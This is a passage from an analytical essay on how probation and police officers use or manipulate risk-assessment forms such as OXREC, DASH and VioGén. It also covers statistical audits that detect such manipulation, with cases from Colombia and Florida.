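Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, suggest another explanation. They used decision trees, which repeatedly split cases into smaller groups, to look for patterns in overrides among 15,744 people in Quebec. Overrides were rare and occurred under a few specific combinations of circumstances. The researchers think officers override when the predicted risk doesn't match how they believe they need to manage the person. This fits the federal officers who raised a risk level because of electronic monitoring. A form with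 separate boxes for risk and workload would let officers record the extra work of monitoring without changing the predicted risk.

Some of the researchers had an interest in the tools. Wormith received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI, and Lowenkamp helped to build the PCRA. But the results come from arrest and reoffending records, and several teams got results in the same direction. MHS's *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* also accepts the finding. MHS publishes the LS/CMI, so it has a reason to defend the tool, but the override is also a feature of its product.

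Developers of risk tools have suggested limiting overrides to 10% of assessments, or even 2% to 3%. Cohen and his co-authors want officers to use overrides sparingly but oppose a ban, partly because officers might manipulate the scores instead, as they could under Virginia's 15% limit. If officers had done that, none of these studies could have compared the original risk levels with the adjusted ones.

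### The Dutch probation services' faulty formula

*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a 2026 report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, shows why officers should not always follow the tool. It examined the OXREC, a 13-item formula that estimates the chance of reoffending within two years. The three Dutch probation organisations used the formula more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024 to advise prosecutors and courts.

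The inspectorate found that the software had contained errors since its introduction in 2018. Its builders had swapped the formulas for people in detention and people outside it, and had entered the wrong weight for drug problems. The probation services had also left out two items without recalculating the other weights. In a computer simulation of every possible combination of answers, about 21% of the results for general reoffending fell into the wrong risk level, with about 14% too low and 7% too high. The figures for real defendants may differ, since some combinations of answers are much more common than others.

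One of the missing items was severe mental illness. The software treated everyone as if they had none, and officers had no way to record it. The original formula assigns a higher risk to people with severe mental illness, so a Dutch officer who overrode the result upward for someone with psychosis would have been correcting an error. American officers who cited substance abuse, by contrast, were usually counting something the score already included.

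The Dutch version also defines 11 of the 13 items differently from the researchers who developed the formula. For example, the researchers counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after children. An officer can therefore follow the Dutch instructions exactly and still enter an answer that doesn't fit the weight attached to it.

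Officers could depart from the OXREC if they gave reasons, but their final judgement matched it in 78% of cases. This alone doesn't show that they deferred to it, because they could have reached the same conclusion independently. The figure also combines cases the software got right with cases it got wrong, so it doesn't show whether officers noticed the errors, as staff in Allegheny County did.

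Some officers did seem to defer to the OXREC. The software showed them its result and immediately prompted them for their final judgement. Some of the five officers the inspectorate interviewed said the OXREC counted as much as their own view and could decide a doubtful case. A training podcast told staff that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. If an officer thought the risk was medium but the OXREC result was low, the podcast suggested checking whether the percentage was a point or two below the cut-off for medium, and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly.

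The Virginia officer who tried out answers near a cut-off was looking for a score that matched the officer's own judgement. The Dutch training encouraged officers to bring their judgement into line with the score, which removes much of the value of having a second opinion on file.

In July 2025, the inspectorate told the probation services about its first findings, and they began to correct the software. State Secretary Van Bruggen (2026) told parliament in March 2026 that the inspectorate's investigation had revealed the nature and scale of the problems. Officers had been comparing their own assessments with the results since 2018, but the swapped formulas had gone unnoticed.

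## Police officers who fill in domestic-abuse risk forms

Police use domestic-abuse risk forms mainly to protect the victim, and a higher risk level usually brings her more help. If an officer leaves out a fact, the victim may not get a panic alarm or a referral to a specialist. Officers also have to gather many of the facts by talking to her, sometimes just after an assault, and she may be frightened or still living with the suspect.

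Police officers have a different role in assessing domestic-abuse risk in England and Wales than in Spain. Most English and Welsh forces use the DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence) form. Spain uses VioGén, the interior ministry's system for cases of men's violence against current or former female partners.

| | DASH | VioGén |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer enters | The victim's answers to 27 questions | The officer's own answers, from several sources |
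| Who sets the risk level | The officer | Software, from the answers |
| Levels | Standard, medium, high | Low, medium, high, extreme |
| Can the officer depart from the result? | There is no calculated result | Yes, but only upward |

An officer's freedom to set the risk level affects what they gain by changing an answer. An English officer who thinks a case is minor can grade it as standard whatever the answers are, although a supervisor may ask why. A Spanish officer who thinks the calculated level is too high can lower it only by changing the answers.

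### How the DASH works

Chief police officers endorsed the DASH risk form in 2009 so that forces would collect the same information about every case. Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023), in *The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, found no published evaluation of the pilots that preceded the endorsement. The first officer to respond asks the questions at the scene or soon afterwards, records a yes or no for each, adds notes and chooses a risk level.

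Police forces differ in who sets the final risk level, according to *Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019). In some forces a specialist sets it later, in others the responding officer sets it and a specialist audits some cases, and in the rest a second assessor reviews every case. A reviewer who works only from the form can correct a risk level that doesn't fit the answers. But if the officer never asked about strangulation and still ticked "no", the reviewer has no reason to doubt that answer.

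### The officer effect in 118,512 forms

Myhill and his co-authors measured how much the answers depended on who filled in the form. They obtained all 118,512 DASH forms that one English force completed between March 2018 and April 2021. About 3,000 officers filled them in, averaging 38.5 forms each, and one officer completed 974. Excluding the 21 busiest officers made almost no difference to the results.

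The researchers used a multilevel model, which separates differences between officers from differences between forms by the same officer. They fitted it to each question in turn:

log-odds of "yes" = β + uⱼ

β is the log-odds of a "yes" for a typical officer, and uⱼ is how far officer j differs from that. An officer with a positive uⱼ records "yes" more often than colleagues do. The model assumes that these differences follow a bell curve with variance σ².

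From this the researchers calculated the intra-class correlation, or ICC, the share of the variation that lies between officers. For a yes/no question, the standard formula is:

ICC = σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

The term π²/3, about 3.29, represents the variation between forms by the same officer. An ICC of 0 would mean that knowing who filled in a form doesn't help predict the answer, while an ICC of 1 would mean that each officer always records the same answer, whatever the victim said.

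The table gives results for seven of the questions. The last column shows the range within which about two-thirds of officers would fall, estimated from the published percentages and ICCs.

| Question, in brief | "Yes" on all forms | ICC | "Yes" rates of the middle two-thirds of officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury in the current incident | 13.9% | 0.07 | 8–20% |
| Victim very frightened | 34.0% | 0.13 | 19–50% |
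| Controlling or excessively jealous | 20.1% | 0.17 | 9–33% |
| Ever tried to strangle, choke, suffocate or drown her | 8.8% | 0.20 | 3–15% |
| Abuser threatened or attempted suicide | 14.8% | 0.28 | 4–27% |
| Sexual abuse | 4.3% | 0.29 | 1–7% |
| Abuser has hurt anyone else | 11.0% | 0.32 | 2–21% |

On the last question, officers near the top of the range recorded harm to other people about ten times as often as officers near the bottom. For current injuries, which officers can often see, the difference was less than threefold.

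The total number of "yes" answers averaged 4.4 per form and had an ICC of 0.17, meaning that 17% of the variation in the total was between officers and the rest was between forms filled in by the same officer. Myhill and his co-authors cite a review of ordinary surveys in which the interviewer typically accounted for 1.5% to 3.2% of the variation in answers. The officer's share was well above that range for every DASH question.

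The ICC can also miss errors, because it measures only how much officers differ from one another. If every officer in the force ticked "no" for sexual abuse without asking about it, the ICC would be zero, however many of those answers were wrong.

Questions later in the form tended to have higher ICCs (the correlation with question order was 0.41). Some officers may have stopped early or rushed the end, or victims may have stopped engaging. It was impossible to tell from the data, because the force recorded "no" whether the answer was no, the victim refused to answer or nobody asked the question. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, though, since the last two questions, on harm and threats to children, had ICCs of only 0.18.

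### What officers did with the questions

Fieldwork by the same researchers suggests how these differences arise. In three projects between 2012 and 2020, they spent about 580 hours with officers in six forces and carried out in-depth interviews.

One officer admitted to asking only the questions that seemed most relevant and ticking "no" for the rest. The officer accepted that this was "almost guessing their answer". Some versions of the form had a "not stated" box that would have avoided the problem.

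Suppose a victim's true answer is "yes" to 15 of the form's 27 questions. The officer asks only the first 20 and ticks "no" for the last seven, so the form shows 12 "yes" answers instead of 15. SafeLives, a domestic-abuse charity, suggests that organisations other than the police refer a victim to a conference of local agencies when there are 14 "yes" answers, and some police forces have adopted the same cut-off. In one of those forces, this victim could miss the referral because the officer didn't ask her every question.

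A false "no" of this kind is not clearly an honest error or input manipulation. The officer knows that the victim never gave that answer, but may have entered it to save time or avoid an awkward question rather than to lower the risk level.

Other officers asked the question but steered the answer. One said to a victim, "he doesn't control you, does he?" Another asked whether the man was "skint", although the DASH asks about financial issues such as whether the victim depends on the abuser for money. A woman whose well-paid partner controlled all her spending could truthfully have said no to that.

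Some officers heard a disclosure of abuse and recorded the opposite. One woman said that her partner always had to get his way, so she did what he wanted "to keep the peace". The officer ticked "no" for controlling behaviour. She also said that he had strangled her, and when the officer asked whether he had just grabbed her or squeezed tightly, she confirmed that he had squeezed. The officer ticked "no" for strangulation too, and said in a later briefing that the man had grabbed her by the throat.

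The changes went in both directions. One officer said he recorded only a "definite yes". Yet he ticked "yes" for threats to kill, although the question asks only about threats the victim believed and he had noted that she didn't believe them. On the same form, he ticked "no" for control and jealousy after writing that the man kept tabs on her.

The clearest case of input manipulation came from an officer who disagreed with the control room about whether an incident was domestic. When told to complete a DASH anyway, the officer would fill it in from the earlier conversation without calling the victim back, and "make that DASH sound like a low risk just to prove my point". The officer could have chosen the standard risk level without changing the answers, but a form full of "no" answers makes that level look justified and gives a reviewer no inconsistency to find.

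Officers could also avoid the form altogether. In one case, a neighbour reported a man behaving threateningly outside his former partner's house. The officers stayed for 10 to 15 minutes, decided he had committed no crime and did not contact the woman, who was out. They did not complete a DASH, although force policy required one in every case. A few weeks later, the woman was seriously injured when she jumped from a first-floor window to escape an attack by the same man. Nobody can know whether a form would have prevented this, but without one, the case would be missing from any study of recorded answers.

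Some mistakes came from the form's wording. One victim gave a literal but misleading "no" when asked whether her former partner constantly contacted, followed or harassed her. Her reason was that it wasn't constant, but she then described at least two incidents of stalking, including one in which he had waited outside a male friend's house.

Skipping a question was sometimes reasonable. One officer interviewed an elderly woman with early dementia whose son appeared to be having a psychotic episode. The officer left out the sexual question and wrote on the form that it was not appropriate, so a later reader could see that nobody had asked it.

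Many officers distinguished "genuine" victims from people having an argument, and some suspected women of exaggerating to get a partner into trouble. Officers who think this way may be more reluctant to accept a "yes" answer, and they could suspect some groups of women more than others. The study can't show whether they did, because its statistical analysis used only the answers and each officer's identification number.

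### Different officers or different cases

Myhill and his co-authors interpret the ICC as the share of variation that comes from the officer rather than the abuse. That is probably too strong, because the force did not assign officers to cases at random, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. An officer who works nights in a busy town centre may attend different incidents from one who covers villages during the day. If so, their forms would differ even if both officers filled them in perfectly.

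However, differences in cases are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The DASH covers violence between relatives as well as partners, so some officers may have handled more family disputes than others. In the large city force that Turner and colleagues studied, victims had recently separated or tried to separate in 42% of partner cases but only 7% of other cases. If the mix of partner and family cases were the main reason for the officer effect, the question about separation should have one of the highest ICCs, but in the English study its ICC was 0.13, among the lowest. The highest ICCs mostly belong to questions that are awkward to ask or depend on what the victim is willing to disclose, which fits what the researchers saw in the field.

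The researchers also could not tell which forms concerned the same victim, and an earlier study found that over 40% of domestic-abuse incidents involved the same victim and offender. Myhill and his co-authors argue that ignoring repeat victims makes their estimates conservative. That is plausible if different officers attended each time. But if one officer kept returning to the same couple, the similar answers would have looked like an officer effect, and the estimates could be too high.

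None of the six forces in the fieldwork supplied the 118,512 forms, so the researchers did not observe the officers whose answers were modelled. They also deliberately chose examples of bad practice, and stress that they saw careful officers complete thorough assessments. They do not report how often officers ticked "no" for questions they had not asked. The fieldwork shows that this practice exists and could produce a large officer effect, but not how much of the 17% it accounts for.

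Whether officers or cases caused the differences, a "no" on a victim's form about sexual abuse or harm to others is weak evidence that it didn't happen. Comparing officers' answers in this way could also serve as a routine audit.

### Levels chosen for the help they bring

English officers sometimes chose a risk level based on the help it would get the victim. In one force, an officer thought a case was low risk but planned to grade it as medium, because medium cases received at least some intervention and the family needed bereavement support. Another officer thought a woman recorded as medium risk should have been high risk. The woman was frightened and asked for help, but was turned down because funding for measures such as panic alarms covered only high-risk victims.

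The first officer was trying to help, but the grade makes the data less accurate. An analyst who later checks the levels against new attacks will find someone graded medium whom nobody thought was at medium risk. American probation officers caused a similar problem when they raised risk levels to reflect their workload.

The suggested cut-off of 14 also influenced officers, even though national guidance says that the DASH has no cut-off scores. Some were uncomfortable choosing a risk level that the number of "yes" answers didn't support, and described cases as "high-medium". The DASH leaves the level to the officer so that judgement can make up for what the questions miss. An officer who relies on the number of "yes" answers loses that benefit, and the number still depends partly on who asked the questions.

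Police inspectors found that some forces graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk and others more than 80%, according to the Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) at the London School of Economics. Forces may have different caseloads, and some may complete the form only for serious incidents, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the entire gap.

### How VioGén calculates a level

Police officers in Spain no longer choose the risk level, but they still choose the answers on the form. The current rules are in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025. Police must fill in the form themselves and never hand it to the victim. They should try to check what she says against other sources, such as the suspect, witnesses, relatives, documents and the officers who went to the scene. They can answer "yes", "no" or "not known", but should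 use "not known" as little as possible.

That last instruction should encourage officers to make another phone call, but a hurried officer can also comply by changing "not known" to "no". A form that separates the two answers is still better than one that combines them. In the British data that Turner and colleagues analysed, 19% of forms had "not known" for all 27 DASH questions. If officers had ticked "no" instead, those victims would have looked like the safest in the city. Unpublished work by a researcher on the officer-effect study suggests the opposite, since forms with mostly missing or withheld answers had more in common with forms that had many "yes" answers.

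Once the form is complete, VioGén assigns a risk level, and each level has compulsory protection measures. *Auditoría Externa de VioGén*, an outside audit by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas with a foundation for survivors of abuse, explains how an earlier version assigned the level. The software added up weighted answers to give a score from 0 to about 77. A case was medium risk above 21.886, high above 34.715 and extreme above 45.284. The designers chose these cut-offs partly to avoid missing dangerous cases and partly to match the number of cases at each level to the resources available for protection.

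Officers may raise the calculated level only if they see signs of danger that the form's questions don't cover. This restriction should prevent some of the double-counting seen in American probation, where officers often justified an override with a factor already in the score. Police officers can't lower the level, either after the first assessment or in the periodic reviews.

Spanish officers cannot lower the risk level, but they can redo the initial form as many times as necessary until the police report goes to court, for up to 72 hours. This is sensible, because an officer may find a witness the next morning who can fill in several "not known" answers. But it would also let an officer who disagreed with a high level change a doubtful answer and see whether the level fell, much as the Virginia pretrial officer did near a cut-off. The judge would not see the earlier answers, because only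 the final version goes into the report. The audit contains no evidence that Spanish officers do this, but the ban on lowering the level gives an officer who wants a lower one a reason to try.

The ministry stresses that VioGén does not use machine learning and that its cut-offs do not change as it operates. It also says that the tools' accuracy depends closely on the quality of the data officers enter.

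### What the Eticas audit found

Eticas asked the ministry for VioGén's data but did not get it, so it could not compare officers as the English study did. Its statistics came from a public register of 1,000 people killed by partners or former partners, which gave details such as age, nationality and earlier complaints but not officers' answers on the form. Its main evidence on how officers complete the form comes from interviews. The Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence, helped it reach 31 women who had gone through VioGén in four regions between 2019 and 2021. Seven specialist lawyers also answered a survey.

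More than 80% of the women described problems with the form or the interview. Some had gone to the police straight after an attack and struggled to remember events or organise their thoughts. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Others found questions ambiguous or didn't know what VioGén was. About 35% said nobody had told them their risk level, and one thought the score determined how many metres a restraining order covered.

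An officer's attitude could decide whether a victim was assessed at all. An immigrant woman told Eticas that police in one city refused her complaint, told her to go back to her country and blamed her for the abuse. Police in another city treated her well, and VioGén rated her high risk. Another woman was called a liar by an officer, so she waited 12 hours for the shift to change and made her complaint to a different officer.

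The immigrant woman's account is the most direct evidence of prejudice in the audit, but it concerns what happened before officers filled in the form. If she had given up after the first city, VioGén would have had no record of her, and even a perfect check of its completed forms would have missed what happened to her.

Eticas's evidence doesn't support its claim that these problems produce poor or biased inputs in 80% of cases. The figure is a share of 31 women from a survivors' network, not of forms, and an officer can record the right answer even when a woman finds the question confusing. Eticas acknowledges that it can't generalise from such a small sample. Its interviews are much more useful for showing how an assessment can go wrong than for estimating how often that happens.

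The audit's best-known figure, that officers keep the automatic level in 95% of cases, comes from a 2014 source and so predates the current form and rules. Eticas concludes that officers have handed their judgement over to the software. Some probably have, but there are other possible explanations. An officer may agree with the level, or may think it is too high but have to keep it because the rules forbid lowering it. An officer who has already chosen the answers to get a particular level has no need to override it. A high acceptance rate could therefore hide excessive control over the inputs as well as too much trust in the software.

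### Madrid's request for a review

In October 2026 the regional government of Madrid asked Spain's national government for an urgent review of VioGén. One reason was that only 1% of active cases were at high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). Another was that police had rated four of the eight women killed in the region as low risk (Herrera Nieto, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén tras cuatro crímenes machistas*). The regional government had also called for a review earlier in the year, when three of the last four women killed had been rated low risk.

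Madrid's 1% figure is close to the national one, so it is not evidence that officers there manipulated answers. Diario Sabemos' *Más de 100.000 mujeres viven bajo amenaza de la violencia machista* (2026) reported almost 107,000 active cases nationally in November, of which just over a thousand were at high or extreme risk. In Eticas' figures, the share was 0.85% in 2021 and 0.2% in 2015. The designers of the earlier version considered police resources when they set the cut-offs, so the small size of the top group was partly a design choice.

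The figure also counts active cases by their risk level on a particular day, not by the level each woman received when she first went to the police. Officers must reassess an extreme case within 72 hours and a high-risk case within seven days. If the danger falls after an arrest or a court order, the case moves to a lower level, where it may stay for months. High-risk cases would therefore be rare in such a count even if many women started at that level.

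The deaths are a more serious reason for a review, but they can't show on their own that the levels were wrong. Suppose the tool rates 100 of 10,000 women as high risk, and 1 in 100 of that group will be killed, compared with 1 in 5,000 of the other 9,900. On average, one woman in the high-risk group and about two of the rest will be killed. About two-thirds of the deaths would occur at the lower levels, although the tool had correctly identified a group with 50 times the risk.

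A review would need to examine the individual files. An officer may have missed or altered an answer, the formula may have given too little weight to an accurate answer, or the man may have given no sign of what he would do. Comparing the form with a recording of the interview, where one exists, could help separate these explanations. Software faults are another possibility. In November, Sánchez (2026) reported in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* that Spain's transparency council had given the ministry ten days to disclose how many technical incidents VioGén and its successor, VioGén 2, had recorded.

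*El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported on 3 December that the ministry was already working on new risk factors and a new police protocol, after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings. The government was by then only a caretaker, so its successor will have to introduce the changes. Two days earlier, the interior minister had said that the new assessment would include indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026).

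These indicators could identify dangerous men who leave no visible injuries. But English officers differed more on questions of this kind. The ICC was 0.15 for constant contact or stalking and 0.22 for financial issues, compared with 0.07 for a current injury. The new form may therefore capture more of the danger but also depend more on who fills it in, unless the questions are precise and officers learn how to ask them.

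### What has been decided about the DASH

In August 2025, the British safeguarding minister Jess Phillips told the BBC that the DASH "doesn't work". The following month, the National Police Chiefs' Council acknowledged that the DASH has limitations when frontline officers use it, according to Police Professional's *Former police officer to research domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025). A new national centre for policing violence against women and girls promised to consider which tools forces should use, but set no date for withdrawing the DASH.

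The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, had already developed an alternative, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA), after a review found that officers applied the DASH inconsistently. In September 2025 the DARA was still the recommended tool for frontline officers, sometimes with the DASH as a second assessment, but most forces still used the DASH, according to a former officer researching both tools.

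Officers using the DARA ask how often something happens instead of whether it happens. The woman who said her former partner did not "constantly" harass her could have answered "sometimes". In pilots in three forces, officers recorded controlling behaviour more often with the DARA than with the DASH and made more appropriate assessments of risk. But some still failed to raise the risk level after recording controlling behaviour.

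### Models that use police history

Some researchers want to rely less on the interview. Turner and her co-authors first tested whether a statistical model could make better use of the DASH answers. The risk levels officers assigned were little better than random at predicting serious harm within a year, and the model was only modestly better. The officer effect applies directly to such a model, because the model cannot detect a strangulation that an officer recorded as "no".

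CEP proposes a model based mainly on criminal history instead. It analysed 16,203 domestic-abuse cases and found 1,917 repeat attacks, 1,702 of which police using the DASH had failed to grade as high risk. Machine-learning models could identify up to 1,234 of those 1,702. CEP wants police to run such a model when a call comes in, then use a second assessment to separate high-risk cases from false alarms.

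CEP's brief doesn't say how many false alarms the model raised, so the improvement may be less impressive than it sounds. A model that labelled every case high risk would identify all 1,917 repeat attacks but be useless. The comparison would be fairer if the model could label only as many cases high risk as the officers did.

A model based on existing records avoids part of the problem, because the officer at the scene can't lower the score by skipping questions or recording a false "no". The records also come from many officers over several years, so one careless officer has less influence.

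The records still come from police decisions. Suppose two women in different towns each call the police three times about a former partner who follows her and controls her money. Officers in the first town record two harassment offences. Officers in the second treat each call as an argument and record no crime. The model receives a record of two offences for one man and none for the other, although both behaved in the same way. Individual officers' habits may average out over time, but abuse that officers generally fail to recognise will remain under-recorded.

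The same records also determine whether the prediction counts as right. If the second man continues to control his former partner but police never record an attack, the model's low score will count as a success. The same can happen when victims don't report abuse. Eticas cites a Spanish survey in which only 21.7% of women who had experienced gender violence reported it. A model can therefore do well in testing because the same abuse is missing from both its inputs and the outcomes used to check it.

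Myhill and his co-authors warn that this could create a feedback loop, in which a model directs attention towards the kinds of abuse that police already record. They accept that predicting physical violence is useful, but expect such models to perform poorly on cases with severe control and little violence. That seems right, and CEP's two-step plan could make the problem worse. If police gave the second assessment only to victims the model had flagged, a woman whose partner had no record might never be asked the questions that could reveal the control.

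## Audits that use the records an agency already holds

The English police force whose forms revealed an officer effect already had the answers and officer identification numbers needed to detect it. Most agencies that use risk forms also store the scores and final decisions, and many can look up later arrests. These records can reveal patterns that honest scoring would be unlikely to produce, though they rarely show whether a particular answer is true.

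### Too many scores just below a cut-off

An officer who changes answers to get people released will tend to have too many scores just below the cut-off and too few just above it. An auditor can look for this pattern by comparing each officer's scores with those of colleagues who handle similar cases. This requires every recorded score and the name of the officer who entered it.

The invented five-item tool recommends release at a score of 4 and detention at a score of 5. Suppose an officer has 200 cases. At the agency's overall rates, 28 of them would score 4 and 24 would score 5, but 42 of the officer's cases score 4 and 10 score 5.

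The total is 52 either way, so only the split is unusual. Across the agency, 28 out of every 52 people with one of these two scores have a 4, or about 54%. If the officer's 52 cases followed that rate, the number of 4s would vary around 28 with a standard error of:

√(52 × 0.54 × 0.46) ≈ 3.6

The officer has 42, which is 14 more than expected, or about 3.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a count of 42 or more about one time in 20,000.

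This is strong evidence that the officer's scores differ from the agency's, but the caseload could explain the difference. For example, many of the people arrested in the officer's town may work at a large warehouse. If 65% of borderline defendants there honestly score 4, the expected number rises to about 34, and the officer's 42 is only 2.4 standard errors above it. Auditors should therefore compare officers who work in the same court, on the same shifts and with similar charges.

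Auditors must also allow for the number of officers they test. Among 100 honest officers, about two will be at least 2 standard errors above expectation by luck. A result of 3.9 standard errors is much harder to dismiss, since it would occur by chance in only about one in 200 agencies of that size. It is weaker evidence if the auditor tried several cut-offs, years and groups and reported only the most striking result. With small caseloads, bias is easier to miss. If an officer had 50 cases instead of 200, the same proportions would be only about 1.9 standard errors from expectation.

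With the invented tool, an auditor can also check whether an officer defines work generously or changes the answer depending on the score. Unemployment is worth 1 point and every other item is worth 2, so people with even scores are recorded as employed and people with odd scores as unemployed. An officer who counts every casual job as employment will have too many 2s compared with 3s, and too many 6s compared with 7s. If the excess appears only at 4, the officer is probably reconsidering the answer when it affects the recommendation.

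An officer who lowers ten scores from 5 to 4 and raises ten others from 4 to 5 will pass the test, even if all the lowered scores belong to one group and all the raised scores to another. Running the calculation separately for each group would reveal this. If officers across the agency change answers, the agency's rates already include the changes, and no single officer's rates look unusual. The auditor then needs an outside comparison, such as scores from before the cut-off existed.

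### Why standard density tests suit these scores badly

Economists have a well-known test for the same problem, because many of their studies compare people just above and just below a cut-off. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed checking whether the density of scores, meaning the number of people at each point on the scale, jumps at the cut-off. This works well for a score that can take almost any value, such as income, where about as many people should fall just above the cut-off as just below it.

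On a form with ten possible totals, the number of people doesn't change smoothly from one score to the next. If three-quarters of an agency's defendants were unemployed, the invented tool would produce many odd scores and few even ones without any manipulation, so the number of people would jump at nearly every point on the scale, including the cut-off.

Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, warns that conventional tests can perform poorly on discrete scores, and proposes a test designed for them. His test still needs frequencies to change fairly smoothly from one score to the next, and the frequencies from the invented tool wouldn't.

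A simpler option is to count the cases on each side of the cutoff and calculate how likely that split would be by chance. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) notes that this binomial test works for whole-number scores and gives an exact probability even in small samples. But the auditor has to choose the expected split, and *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) uses even odds for close US Senate elections. Of the 40 closest, the Democrats lost 15 and won 25, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

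Even odds make sense for very close elections, but there is no reason to expect equal numbers of 4s and 5s on a risk form. Testing against even odds would put the officer with 42 and 10 at 4.4 standard errors from expectation instead of 3.9, because it would count an agency-wide difference as the officer's own.

Two methods from 2026 extend these tests, although neither solves the problem for short forms. Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, adapt a rule about leading digits that investigators use to detect fraud. They use the rule's percentages to divide the scores on each side of the cut-off into nine bands, then check whether the two sides are symmetrical. This leaves the researcher fewer choices and can show where an imbalance lies. But the invented tool has only five possible scores on each side, too few for nine bands, and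 risk scores can be asymmetrical around a cut-off even when no one has manipulated them.

*Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) describes a test for cut-offs that depend on several scores at once, as in San Francisco's matrix of two six-point scores. The test checks whether about half of the cases closest to the boundary fall on each side, along every stretch of it. Checking each stretch helps because officers might change scores in only one corner of a matrix. With scores as coarse as San Francisco's, though, an auditor would again have to replace "about half" with the rate among comparable officers.

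### Colombia's poverty score

The clustering test revealed manipulation on a national scale in Colombia, where eligibility for subsidised health insurance depended on a score. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. Municipal staff interviewed households about their homes, education, work and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Families scoring 47 or less qualified.

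In the early years, the number of families did not clearly jump at the cut-off score of 47. The central government explained the formula to municipal officials sometime after July 1997. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew over time.

Camacho and Conover then recalculated the scores from the stored answers. Most matched the recorded scores, so in most places someone had changed the answers or entered false ones from the start, rather than typing in a lower score. A few municipalities recorded scores that the formula could not produce.

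The researchers also searched for families whose answers were nearly identical to those of others in the same municipality and month. They flagged about 415,000 people in the places where this was most common, and 97% of them scored below 47. One municipality reported interviewing about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. A clustering test would have missed these people because 31 is far from the cut-off.

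Other explanations for the jump don't fit the evidence. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, but their scores don't cluster just below 47. A recession in 1999 could have made people poorer, but that would not explain a jump so precisely at the cut-off. The researchers also found no jump when they applied the same formula to separate household surveys from 1997 and 2003. Municipalities did not appear to have switched to interviewing poorer neighbourhoods either.

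The jump was larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer, but only among interviews in the six months before the next vote. This suggests that local politicians were behind much of the manipulation, but it doesn't show who changed any particular answer. Camacho and Conover estimate very roughly that three million people had their scores changed.

This evidence is unusually convincing because the jump appeared soon after officials learned the formula. An agency that adopts a risk tool can look for the same pattern if it keeps data from the first months of use. But Colombia had millions of records and a score with many possible values, while a pretrial agency may have a few thousand cases a year and a dozen possible scores.

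### Edit histories

A log of changes is the most direct evidence that an officer has been trying out answers. The auditor needs every version of the form, with its time, user and score. The auditor then compares how often officers change an answer when doing so would move the person across a cut-off with how often they make the same change when it would not.

Suppose an officer first records 30 people with a score of 5 as unemployed, then changes the answer to "employed" for 12 of them (40%). The officer makes the same change for only 3 of 60 people (5%) who first scored 3 or 7, where it can't affect the recommendation. Such a large difference is hard to explain unless the score influenced which answers the officer reconsidered.

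The new answers could still be true. An officer may phone employers only in borderline cases and correct real mistakes. But people with other scores don't get the same check, and the officer may be more willing to phone for some groups than for others. The auditor can test for this by taking people with the same first score and comparing how often their answers were changed in each group.

An officer who knows how many points each answer adds can avoid leaving evidence in the edit log by calculating the score before entering anything. These audits also require software that keeps a log, and Virginia's may not. There appear to be no published audits of edit histories for criminal justice risk tools, so it is uncertain how much such audits would reveal.

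### Comparing officers with one another

Scorer-effect tests use all of an officer's answers, not only those near a cut-off. The auditor needs these answers, the officers' identities and enough information to compare similar cases. As with the English domestic-abuse forms, the auditor calculates the intra-class correlation (ICC), which measures the share of variation that lies between officers. Myhill and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an ICC above 0.05 is a small-to-medium effect and one of 0.1 or more is large.

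A large ICC doesn't show which officers are right and, as with those forms, may partly reflect different caseloads. It also doesn't show group bias, because a strict officer may be equally strict with everyone. To test for that, the model has to let each officer treat the groups differently:

log-odds of "yes" = β + uⱼ + (γ + vⱼ)G

G is 1 for people in one group and 0 for people in the other. As before, uⱼ is how much officer j differs from a typical officer. γ is the average gap between the groups, and vⱼ is how much officer j's gap differs from that average. If most officers record a drug history equally often for both groups but one officer records it much more often for one group, that officer's vⱼ will be large.

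The weakness is that γ combines real differences between the groups with any bias that all the officers share. To separate the two, an auditor needs some officers known not to favour anyone.

### Speeding tickets in Florida

Goncalves and Mello (2018) studied speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol in *A Few Bad Apples?*. A ticket for driving 10 mph over the limit costs about $75 more than one for 9 mph over, and officers choose which speed to write down. More than 30% of tickets were for exactly 9 mph over, while fewer than 1% were for 8 or 10, according to EconoFact's summary of the research, *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021). Officers were clearly writing down lower speeds to save drivers money.

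White drivers got the lower speed on 34% of their tickets and minority drivers on 25%. The difference could have been fair if minority drivers had been going faster, but the records show only the speed the officer charged.

About a third of officers almost never wrote a ticket for 9 mph over the limit. The researchers assumed that these officers recorded true speeds, and used their tickets to estimate how fast drivers of each race were going. In the working paper, minority drivers were going 1.5 mph faster on average, but only 0.4 mph faster after adjusting for the county and the driver's characteristics, which was too little to explain the gap in leniency.

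The researchers then estimated each lenient officer's bias:

bias of officer j = (Wⱼ − Mⱼ) − (W₀ − M₀)

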